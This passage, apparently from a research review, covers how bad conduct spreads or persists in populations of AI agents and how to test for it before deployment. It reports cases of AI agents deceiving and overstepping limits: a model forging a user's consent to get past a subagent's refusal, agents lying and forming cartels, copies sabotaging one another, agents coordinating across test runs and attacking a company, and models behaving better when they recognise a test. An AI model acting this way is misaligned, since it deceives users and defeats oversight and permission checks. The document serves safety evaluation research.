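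Suppose bad agents raise the rate of bad conduct by 16 points and then leave. With feedback of 0.5, the increase among the remaining agents shrinks to 8 points, then 4, then 2, until it disappears. With feedback of 1.5, it grows to 24 points and then 36, and stops growing only when nearly all of them have switched to bad conduct and the response levels off. The population can then stay that way even though the original bad agents are gone.

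In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the feedback is highest when the majority and the bias cancel out, where it equals β, so a lasting shift requires a β above 1. In the alert study, the feedback at the peaceful rate was about 0.47. Magistrali and Shani also calculated an upper bound on the feedback across all possible dismissal rates. One more remembered dismissal raised an agent's own probability of dismissing the alert by at most 18 points. An agent's memory has five places, so the bound is five times that, or 0.904.

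A bound below 1 rules out a second stable state in the fitted model, but the estimate is close to 1. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their peaceful runs, the 95% range for the bound was 0.783 to 1.021, so they cannot exclude a value above 1. Even with a bound above 1, a shift would not necessarily last, because the bound assumes the steepest part of the curve applies everywhere. Over the range of rates that agents could reach without bad agents, the feedback was at most about 0.61.

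Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, could also matter. Magistrali and Shani ran their agents at 0.7. They calculated that the bound would rise to 1.03 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 1.19 at 0.2, which De Marzo and colleagues used, but didn't run populations at either temperature. De Marzo and colleagues found that the response curves of two other models barely changed between 0.1 and 0.5, so temperature probably isn't the main explanation.

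The choice of model explains more of the difference between the studies. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in the alert populations, was among the least conformist of the nine models that De Marzo and colleagues tested. Llama populations always returned to their preferred side on the question about gender and sex, where Gemma 3 27B could become stuck. So the studies hardly disagree about the one model they share. Magistrali and Shani tried to include models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but these almost always gave the same answer to a given alert, which left too little variation to fit a forecast. It is therefore unknown whether a more conformist model would recover in the alert task.

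What agents can see also matters. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw everyone's opinion and always knew which side had the majority, whereas an agent that remembers five encounters has only a small sample. If 60% of the population dismisses an alert, five random encounters will show a majority for dismissal only 68% of the time, so the agent's response follows the true majority less closely. Short memories do not prevent lasting shifts, though, since conventions in the naming game were stable with memories just as short. Agents in that game had no evidence to judge by, and neither name was better than the other.

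The feedback also has to come from agents that are interacting. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures how far a model moves its stated opinion towards a neighbour's, but warns that this figure must come from the same kind of interaction it is meant to predict. Magistrali and Shani ran into this problem on the second alert, when a forecast based on showing invented histories to a single agent overestimated dismissals in the peaceful population by 18 points.

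Feedback can differ between kinds of conduct even within one model. A rough estimate of it is the change in the honest agents' dismissals divided by the change in what they saw. With six bad agents among the 12, this is about 0.5 for the second borderline alert. For the alert with an explicit rule, it is about 0.07 when the bad agents argued and less than 0.001 when they were silent. A population that shifts on a judgment call may therefore barely change on a clear prohibition, and its recovery on the judgment call is weak evidence of how it would recover on the prohibition. None of these studies measured the feedback for lying, theft or sabotage, so they cannot show whether a few bad agents could spread such conduct through a population, or whether it would last.

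## Are well-behaved agents replaced by others?

An agent can keep the rules among rule-breakers and still disappear, because its users may switch to an agent that earns them more. The population then gets worse even though no agent has changed its conduct. Game theorists describe this kind of change with replicator dynamics, in which types that earn more than the average grow in share and types that earn less shrink. If type i has a share xᵢ and earns fᵢ, and the population as a whole earns f̄ on average, then

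rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄).

Only earnings relative to the average matter, so a type can take over while everyone's earnings fall.

### Who survives in the prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, where another round follows with probability 0.8, a match lasts five rounds on average. Two agents that always cooperate earn 10 each. An agent that always defects earns 15 against an unconditional cooperator, which earns nothing, and two defectors earn 5 each. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally and partners meet at random, cooperators average 10x and defectors average 15x + 5(1 − x), or 5 + 10x. Defectors earn 5 points more at every value of x, so unconditional cooperators die out however many there are at the start.

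Agents that play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, have a better chance. Two of them earn 10 each. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat agent loses the first round and then defects too, so it earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. If a share x of the agents play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the tit-for-tat agents average 4 + 6x and the defectors average 5 + 2x. The tit-for-tat share grows only if x is above a quarter.

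The outcome is less obvious when all three types are present. Suppose they start with equal shares, and at each step a type's share grows or shrinks by the ratio of its earnings to the average:

| Step | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| 10 | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| 15 | 1% | 69% | 30% |
| 20 | 1% | 89% | 10% |

Defectors do well until they run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit, and then tit-for-tat overtakes them. The population ends up cooperating, but hardly any unconditional cooperators are left. This is a problem for a developer who wants an agent to keep cooperating whatever others do, because selection removes that type first.

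Unconditional cooperators can come back once the defectors are gone, because the two cooperative types then earn the same and their shares can drift. If the share of unconditional cooperators rises above 37.5%, a few new defectors can earn more than the average and spread.

### Early experiments with language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied selection among agents running on models that are now old. Twelve agents on the same model played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and a recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors saw how the recipient had treated its last partner and how that partner had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

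Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This looks like a threshold for initial giving, though five runs are too few to establish one.

Selection may not have been the only cause. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. How a model responds to its predecessors' strategies can therefore make new agents more or less generous, regardless of which agents survive.

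Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers turned into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three styles of prompt. Selection then worked as follows:

1. Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, play each other for 1,000 rounds per match. In every match, an agent draws a random strategy from those written for its attitude.
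2. One agent is chosen for copying, with a probability proportional to its score, and its copy replaces an agent picked at random.
3. The process repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude.

The aggressive strategies often outscored their opponents but still earned less overall. When GPT-4o had criticised and rewritten its own strategies, an aggressive strategy averaged 2.57 points a round when playing a cooperative one, which averaged 2.53. But two cooperative strategies earned 2.99 each when they met, and cooperative agents did better overall whatever their share of the population. For GPT-4o's first drafts, the published payoffs imply that in a population of only aggressive and cooperative agents, the cooperative ones earn more only once they exceed about 22% of the population. For Claude's first drafts, the threshold is about 9%. The cooperative strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat,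 so these results don't show much about how agents that keep cooperating with a defector would do.

### What newer models do

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this design in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, with the range across models and prompts. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite one:

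| Aggressive agents at the start | Errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four newer Western models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

If attitude made no difference, aggressive agents would replace the others 33% of the time from the first starting point and 67% from the second. Without errors, they usually did so less often. Errors removed most of their disadvantage, because an agent that retaliates cannot tell an accident from an attack. For example, two cooperative Claude 3.5 strategies earned almost 3 points a round without errors and about 2 with them.

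In these runs, well-behaved agents did not generally fare worse with newer models than with older ones. With the plain prompt and an equal start, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Chinese models differed widely by company. When aggressive agents started in the majority, they took over in 17% of runs for Kimi and 45% for GLM. Coding ability cannot easily explain this gap, because the same model turned all the Chinese models' strategies into code.

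However, a single model wrote all the strategies in each of these populations. The results therefore show which instructions would spread among users of one model, not which model would win in a mixed population.

### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did mix models, and good conduct fared much worse. Six models wrote strategies for three group games under instructions to be either collective or exploitative. One was a public goods game, one involved a shared resource that recovers slowly, and one gave everyone a benefit if at least half the group contributed.

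Willis and colleagues first tested each model's strategies with one another. When all the instructions were exploitative, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the minimum possible in the public goods game. In the shared-resource game, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst outcome unless most strategies were collective, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. The researchers conclude that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when told to favour individual gain.

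Part of this difference comes from how well the models followed instructions. Mistral's exploitative and collective strategies were nearly the same, so it did less damage mainly because it hardly responded to the request to exploit. Claude responded strongly to both kinds of request, and only its collective strategies reached the best possible outcome in the shared-resource game at every group size. The finding is more a warning about what capable models do for selfish users than evidence that newer models are selfish by default.

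The researchers then simulated 512 users, evenly divided among the 12 combinations of model and instruction. In each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choice. The others copied someone else, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and 10% of the copies changed at random. The table shows the most common combination at the end of 100 simulations, and how much of the possible gain from cooperation the population achieved:

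| Game | Groups of 4 | Gain achieved | Groups of 64 | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative Claude (100 runs) | 20% | Exploitative Claude (100) | 12% |
| Benefit if half contribute | Exploitative Claude (50) or GPT-5 Mini (50) | 52% | Exploitative Claude (100) | 20% |
| Shared resource | Collective Gemini (91) | 73% | Exploitative Claude (98) | 5% |

None of the winners in groups of four reached 75% of the population within 200 generations, so they were only partly dominant. Results for small groups were also less bleak in a later version of the study, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a different copying rule. In the public goods game, 40% of users in groups of four ended up with collective instructions, compared with 10% in groups of 64.

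Cooperators do worse in large groups for two reasons. First, if half the users choose collective instructions, one in 16 random groups of four will consist only of collective agents, and its members will earn more than most other users. This will practically never happen in a group of 64. Second, a contributor in this public goods game gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64.

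### Why pairs and groups differ

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two sets of results and leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains it. Another likely reason is that an agent with one partner can stop cooperating with a defector without hurting anyone else.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* allows a closer comparison because it uses the same small model, Gemma 3 12B, in both settings. Agents had neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions and could send messages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, benevolent agents earned at least as much as the other types against every kind of partner. They averaged 1.90 points a round with each other and 1.68 against deceivers, while deceivers averaged 1.63 against benevolent agents and 1.45 against each other. The deceivers therefore died out under replicator dynamics, in which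 types that earn more become more common. The benevolent agents were more honest than generous, since they cooperated only about a third of the time.

In a four-player public goods game, the result reversed. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 points a round, while the others earned 1.38 each. A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers earned 0.79, while the deceivers earned 3.32. Messages increased the lone deceiver's advantage. Without them, it earned 3.76 and the others 2.14. The two games differ in more than the number of players, but the contrast fits the idea that good conduct survives when agents can withhold cooperation from the one that cheats.

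Cooperative agents can be replaced when retaliation is possible but hard to carry out. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied replicator dynamics to programs written by language models. A cooperative type succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents that maximised their own payoff took over in the Coin Game, where players move around and a tit-for-tat program is harder to write. Rules can make up for this difficulty. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues found that selection raised cooperation once repetition, mediation or contracts made it advantageous. However, some models did well in the starting mixture and then shrank as a share of the population, as defectors do in the three-type example.

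### Do users choose by earnings alone?

These simulations assume that users can see what other agents earn and will copy the successful ones. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching. In the later version of their study, collective instructions generally kept a larger share when users responded less strongly to differences in earnings. Larger payoffs, by contrast, intensified selection and helped unconditional defectors in the finite populations simulated in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026).

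Reputation protects some kinds of good conduct better than others. A user has a strong reason to drop an agent that lies to that user, but less reason to drop one that profits by cheating strangers. Reputation discourages cheating strangers only if they recognise the agent, know its record and refuse to deal with it. Even a good record may bring little reward, as in CoopEval.

Making operators liable when their agents cheat strangers may protect agents that retaliate, even if the liability is too weak to protect unconditional cooperators. In the five-round example, suppose that an agent that always defects costs its operator an expected c points per match in damages or fines. Tit-for-tat then grows once its share exceeds (1 − c)/4, so it can grow from any share if c is just over 1. Unconditional cooperators need c to be above 5, because they do nothing themselves to reduce a defector's earnings.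 If the authorities catch one defector in ten, the fine has to be above 10 points to let tit-for-tat grow from any share, and above 50 to protect unconditional cooperators.

Regulation can also limit which agents spread by restricting which ones users can get. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic scientists sharing their findings, until the 2025 researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers build a bias towards collective welfare into their models. A developer that did this alone could lose users to competitors, so requiring it of all developers would work better. None of these studies observed real users, so it is unknown how much such pressures would offset the appeal of higher earnings.

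### When selection protects good conduct

Cooperation is most likely to survive selection when two agents deal with each other for a long time, can tell a breach from an accident, and can walk away. Enough cooperative agents also have to be present at the start. Agents that contribute to a large common pool lack these protections, so they will tend to disappear unless contracts or penalties make free riding unprofitable.

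Honesty towards a partner can survive for the same reason cooperation can. But when two agents work together to deceive a third party, neither has a reason to punish the other, and both may earn more than honest agents do. Rules that protect outsiders therefore need someone else to enforce them, even when all agents in a population cooperate perfectly with each other.

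## Can a test before deployment predict conduct in a mixed population?

A developer has to decide whether to release an agent before it has worked with the agents it will encounter in deployment. The only evidence is how the agent behaved in tests, and how well that predicts its later conduct depends heavily on which other agents the tests included.

### What developers test now

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on several agents working together on web searches and programming. The section is under capabilities, not in the alignment assessment. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is arranged the same way.

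The alignment assessment in the September card includes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each, an investigator model sets up a situation, plays the user and can invent tool results, and another model scores how the tested model behaved. The investigator could also play a badly behaved agent, but the kinds of scenario the card lists are attempts at misuse, opportunities for misconduct, routine use and open-ended exploration. The tests closest to a mixed population are those on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. A hostile agent might hide instructions this way, but an agent can also set a bad example without giving any instructions.

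Anthropic found misconduct between agents when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, refused to post a code review because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with a message written as if it came from the user. In it, Fable 5.1 said that the user had written the review, when the user had only said "post". An automatic permission check blocked the attempt. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

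In August 2026, Will Anderson looked for multi-agent tests in system cards and found only the capability tests in the Opus 5 card and Vending Bench Arena, where models run competing businesses (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Cooperative AI Foundation). The arena still revealed a side effect of training. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents and to do business, it lied, formed cartels and refused refunds in the arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

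Anthropic has published more probing experiments outside its system cards. In one, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. The copies mistook one another for saboteurs and began disabling each other's accounts and deploying malicious code. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The three agents differed only in their instructions, so developers can create a mixed population without access to another developer's model.

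Another of these experiments shows that a test of one agent can reveal little about a group. The researchers gave each of four agents only some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. The experiment measured judgement rather than honesty, but a developer who had tested only single agents would have seen hardly any difference between the models.

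Government institutes have not filled the gap. Reid and colleagues, writing for Australia's AI Safety Institute, list evaluating multi-agent systems among the methods that still need work. The UK AI Security Institute came across interaction between agents by accident, during cybersecurity tests. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be independent. If runs can influence one another, a tester who believes the agent is alone may be measuring how it behaves among copies of itself.

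In a more serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. They shared methods on a hidden message board, and one gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Bad conduct may have spread by example here, though Anderson notes that the agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off monitoring and used models with weakened refusals, so we can't tell from this incident how strongly its released models follow other agents.

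### The same score among copies, different conduct in a mixture

Suppose an agent breaks a rule at a rate of 0.01 plus 0.5 times the rate of violations it sees. If it sees none, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. In a large group of copies, everyone breaks the rule at the same rate p, so

p = 0.01 + 0.5p,

which gives p = 0.02, or 2%. Now let a share v of the group break the rule every time. The agent sees violations at a rate of v + (1 − v)p, and

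p = (0.01 + 0.5v) / (1 − 0.5(1 − v)).

With v at 20%, this comes to about 18%. An agent that also starts at 1% but does not respond to others stays at 1% in all three settings.

Agents with quite different response curves can also get the same score among copies:

| Rate when it sees no violations | Slope | Among copies | With 5% constant violators | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
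| 2% | 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.9 | 2% | 32% | 65% |

The last three agents are indistinguishable when tested among copies of themselves. Testing them alone would be misleading, because the agent with the lowest violation rate on its own has by far the highest in the mixed group.

Violations are too rare for a developer to estimate the slope precisely from the first and third columns, although the rate among copies is the starting rate divided by one minus the slope. In 1,000 decisions alone and 1,000 among copies, the agent with slope 0.5 would commit about 10 and 20 violations, and the estimated slope could fall anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9 by chance. Showing the agent a group in which half of all acts were violations would narrow that range to between about 0.44 and 0.56, because the agent would commit about 260 violations in 1,000 decisions.

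Even a precise slope from two settings would not reveal a threshold. To find one, developers have to measure the agent's conduct in populations with several different shares of planted violators.

Anthropic has run a test of this form, but it measured credulity rather than good conduct. An agent chose between routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a rate the researchers varied. As the scout lied more, Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Developers could use the same set-up with a scout that breaks a rule, and count how often the tested agent breaks it too.

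### Residents and visitors

Researchers already have a standard way to vary the majority. It comes from Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, and Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, adapted it to language models. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text. A test combines a situation with a background population whose behaviour the researchers have fixed, and the focal agent enters it in one of two ways:

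- In a resident test, copies of the focal agent form the majority, and a few background agents join them. If the newcomers are uncooperative, the test shows whether the focal agents' cooperation survives.
- In a visitor test, the focal agent is in the minority. If the majority cooperates in some unfamiliar way, the test shows whether the agent recognises this and fits in.

The agent with a slope of 0.5 would have a violation rate of 18% in a resident test with 20% constant violators and 46% in a visitor test with 80%. An agent that ignores others would have the same rate in both, so running both tests shows whether an agent responds to the agents around it.

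An agent that copies whatever it sees would do well as a visitor among cooperators and badly among cheats, so visitor tests need to include majorities that behave badly as well as ones that behave well.

### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues used both designs in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance against raiders, and contestants playing games on a reality show. The teams could practise on published scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios, and the teams didn't know the details or who the other players were. Most, but not all, of the background populations were open to cooperation.

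The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the worst possible result in each scenario to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison. Scenarios that called for discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, negotiation, coordination or following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Weakness at discouraging antisocial behaviour also distinguished the lowest-scoring agents. An agent with this weakness may follow the rules itself but leave bad conduct in place for others to copy.

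The evidence for that finding is limited, because only two of the five situations, the strike and the reality show, tested the ability to discourage antisocial behaviour. Both also tested persuasion and calculation, so it is hard to tell which ability was lacking. The scores also depend on how many players in the whole group cooperated, so they do not measure the focal agent's conduct alone.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. This is a reason not to test an agent only with familiar co-players, though the stories and the number of players had also changed. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams had overfitted their agents to the practice scenarios.

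All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams supplied only the surrounding software, such as memory and planning. The organisers did not want to favour teams with money for better models. As a result, the agents differed in strategy but not in model, and the contest's low average is weak evidence about models released since. The method would work just as well with a different model behind each player.

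### Safe alone and unsafe together

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that developers cannot replace such tests with a proof that each agent is safe in isolation. In the paper's model, an agent follows a fixed rule that determines, from everything the agent has read, whether it runs a program, sends a number to another agent or stops. A group is unsafe if any member ever runs a dangerous program.

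The counterexample needs only two kinds of agent, each with a number. A sender sends its number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets a message with its own number, and otherwise stops. Both are safe on every input when alone, because a sender never runs the program and a receiver never gets a message. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

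It also follows that no list of approved agents can settle which pairs are safe:

1. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list.
2. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are safe together, so they must be on it too.
3. The list now contains sender 1 and receiver 1, which are unsafe together.

The argument depends on defining an agent as "alone" when it starts with an input but never gets a message from another agent. A tester who sent receiver 1 the number 1 would find the fault at once. If every agent refused to run dangerous programs whatever messages it got, no member of a group would run one either. The result therefore supports testing agents with messages from others. Because the agents were constructed for the proof, it doesn't show how often real models have such triggers.

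Testing with messages has two limits of its own. First, if an agent has a secret trigger, the tester may never send it. Second, agents can cause harm together even if each behaves as it did in its test, and even a perfect response curve would not predict that harm. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents can carry out a dangerous computation in harmless pieces, without any agent running the dangerous program. Anderson describes a real case in which a hacking group divided its attacks into innocent-looking tasks for different copies of Claude.

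Checking the whole group at once is possible in principle if every agent has a limited memory. If each agent can be in at most 10,000 states, two agents have up to 100 million joint states and ten have up to 10⁴⁰. Franco and Gershenson prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no shortcut makes the problem easy in the worst case. Developers will therefore have to test a sample of cases.

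### Do mixed models make fewer mistakes?

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found little sign that different models make a team safer than copies of one model would by catching each other's mistakes. The teams wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. In each of five rounds, the team members gave scores and comments, then read a summary or a full copy of what the others had written.

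In teams of copies, the variance of the scores fell, often by half or more. Discussion helped code-writing teams cut their overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But certain flaws became more common in the code that reviewers approved, and these were often the same for different models. The reviewers had become more confident but no better at spotting these flaws.

In the hiring task, the researchers told one agent on the team to favour applicants according to ethnic or gender stereotypes, then withdrew the instruction after two rounds. The bias spread to the other agents and lasted for the rest of the discussion, though that was only three more rounds. The agents may still have been reacting to assessments written under the biased agent's influence. The result resembles the lasting shifts in opinion that De Marzo and colleagues found, but in a task where the shift could harm people.

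Ganesh and colleagues then gave different team members different models and rotated the models among the roles. The security blind spots, the spread of bias and the uneven treatment of research fields all persisted. Mixed teams therefore failed in much the same ways as teams of copies, so a test among copies would have predicted these errors.

Testing an agent only with copies of itself would not reveal how it responds to bad conduct that the copies never show. All the teams worked on a common task and shared their assessments in a set order, so the results may not hold for agents that represent rival companies.

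### Are there too many mixtures to test?

Ten models can form 1,023 combinations before anyone varies their proportions or instructions. Nobody can test them all, and the list changes with every new model release.

Response curves greatly reduce the number of tests. If agents respond only to how much bad conduct they see, ten models need ten curves, from which a developer can calculate the result for any mixture. For straight lines, let model i make up a share wᵢ of the population, with starting rate aᵢ and slope bᵢ. The overall rate of violations is then

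s = (sum of wᵢaᵢ) / (1 − sum of wᵢbᵢ),

where constant violators count as a model with a starting rate of 1 and a slope of 0. Take a population with 20% constant violators, 40% agents with a slope of 0.5 and 40% with a slope of 0.9, with the same starting rates as in the table. The overall rate is 47%. The agents with a slope of 0.5 break the rule 24% of the time, compared with 18% when all the other non-violators were their own copies.

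The formula also implies that if every model in a mixture breaks the rule 2% of the time among its own copies, the mixture will break it 2% of the time too, whatever the slopes. Under these assumptions, mixing different models does no harm by itself, and the danger comes from agents that behave worse than the rest.

The shortcut fails if an agent's conduct depends on who breaks the rule or what they say about it. For example, Magistrali and Shani's forecasts from peaceful logs missed the effect of agents that argued for breaking a rule. Developers would therefore need to check the calculated rates against tests of a few real mixtures of agents.

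The mixtures to test depend on where the agent will work. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. An organisation that governs all the agents can test the exact group it plans to use. Organisations that share a platform under agreed rules could make test versions of their agents available to one another. In an open environment, where no one is in charge, a developer can only guess which other agents its own will meet.

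For that last case, Franco and Gershenson discuss a weaker standard, under which an agent counts as safe if the situations that make it misbehave within a given time are improbable enough. A developer could extend this standard to mixed populations by stating which mixtures of agents it expects and estimating how often the agent would break a rule in them. But an attacker will choose an improbable situation on purpose, so the developer also needs a separate test with agents that try to corrupt the one under test.

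### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Scripted co-players could make a test easier to recognise, because it is odd for an agent to break the same rule every time without explanation.

While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured how often the model reasoned about a grader. Early in reward-based training, it did so in most of the longer coding tasks, even though the instructions had not mentioned a grader. In alignment training tasks, the rate was about 5% at the end. These figures include only what the model wrote down, and the model may think about a grader without behaving differently because of it. Still, given these figures, a developer cannot assume the model takes every test for real work.

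The error this causes could be large. Suppose the agent with a slope of 0.5 recognises half of its tests and never breaks the rule in those. Its measured starting rate and slope would both be half the true values. If 20% of the agents were constant violators, the developer would predict a violation rate of 7%, when the true rate is 18%. The curve would still rise, so the developer could correctly conclude that the agent follows others. A flat curve near zero is harder to interpret, because it could come from an agent that ignores bad examples or from one that recognises every test.

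Developers could make the test harder to recognise by replacing scripted agents with real models instructed to misbehave, or by starting from records of actual work, as Anthropic does in some of its audit sessions. They could also compare runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not. None of these methods would detect a model that recognises a test without saying so, and developers would therefore still have to compare the test results with the model's conduct after release.

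### What a feasible test would vary and report

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose studying populations of agents by changing one condition at a time, such as what agents can see, who acts first, how much they remember or how similar they are. If the group's behaviour changes as well, that condition is probably part of the cause. In a simulated news feed, for example, they varied how many likes an item showed and where it appeared, to find out which of the two made agents flock to it.

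Applied to good conduct, the method could work as follows:

1. Choose one explicit rule that the agent will have to keep in use, and a task in which breaking it pays.
2. Place the agent with nine scripted co-players, of which none, one, two, four or eight break the rule. Keep the model, instructions and payoffs the same throughout.
3. Run each group with violators twice over, once with silent violators and once with violators that argue for what they do.
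4. Replace the scripts with agents on other models and rotate the models among the roles.
5. Remove the violators partway through some of the runs and continue, to see whether the agent's conduct recovers.

The second and third steps have nine conditions in total. At 20 runs per condition, each rule needs 180 runs, about 4% of the number of sessions in Anthropic's audit, so a developer could test ten rules with fewer than half as many runs as the audit has sessions. The runs should not be very expensive, because only one agent in each group needs a language model. The fourth and fifth steps cost more because they need whole groups of models and longer runs, but the developer can focus them on the conditions where the agent's conduct changed most.

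Each rule needs its own curve, since agents that follow others on a judgement call may hardly follow them on a clear prohibition. The length of the runs matters too. In *Emergence World*, a one-week test would have shown the all-Grok town dying out but missed the Claude agent Kade's first rule violation, which came on Day 10 of the mixed town.

The developer should report the violation rate in every condition, with its margin of error. Even if all 20 runs of a condition go well, the chance of a bad run could still be as high as 14%. An average over all conditions is not enough, because it would hide a steep slope or a threshold. The report should also include the worst runs and describe what the agent could see and remember, how the co-players behaved, and how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

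The Gradient Institute recommended in an earlier report that organisations increase an agent's exposure in stages and combine simulations with observation. After a limited release, an operator with a response curve could measure how much bad conduct the agent meets and compare the agent's violation rate with the rate the curve predicts for that level. If the agent breaks the rule much more often than predicted, either it recognised the test or it is responding to something the test left out, and the operator has reason to stop the rollout and look for the cause.
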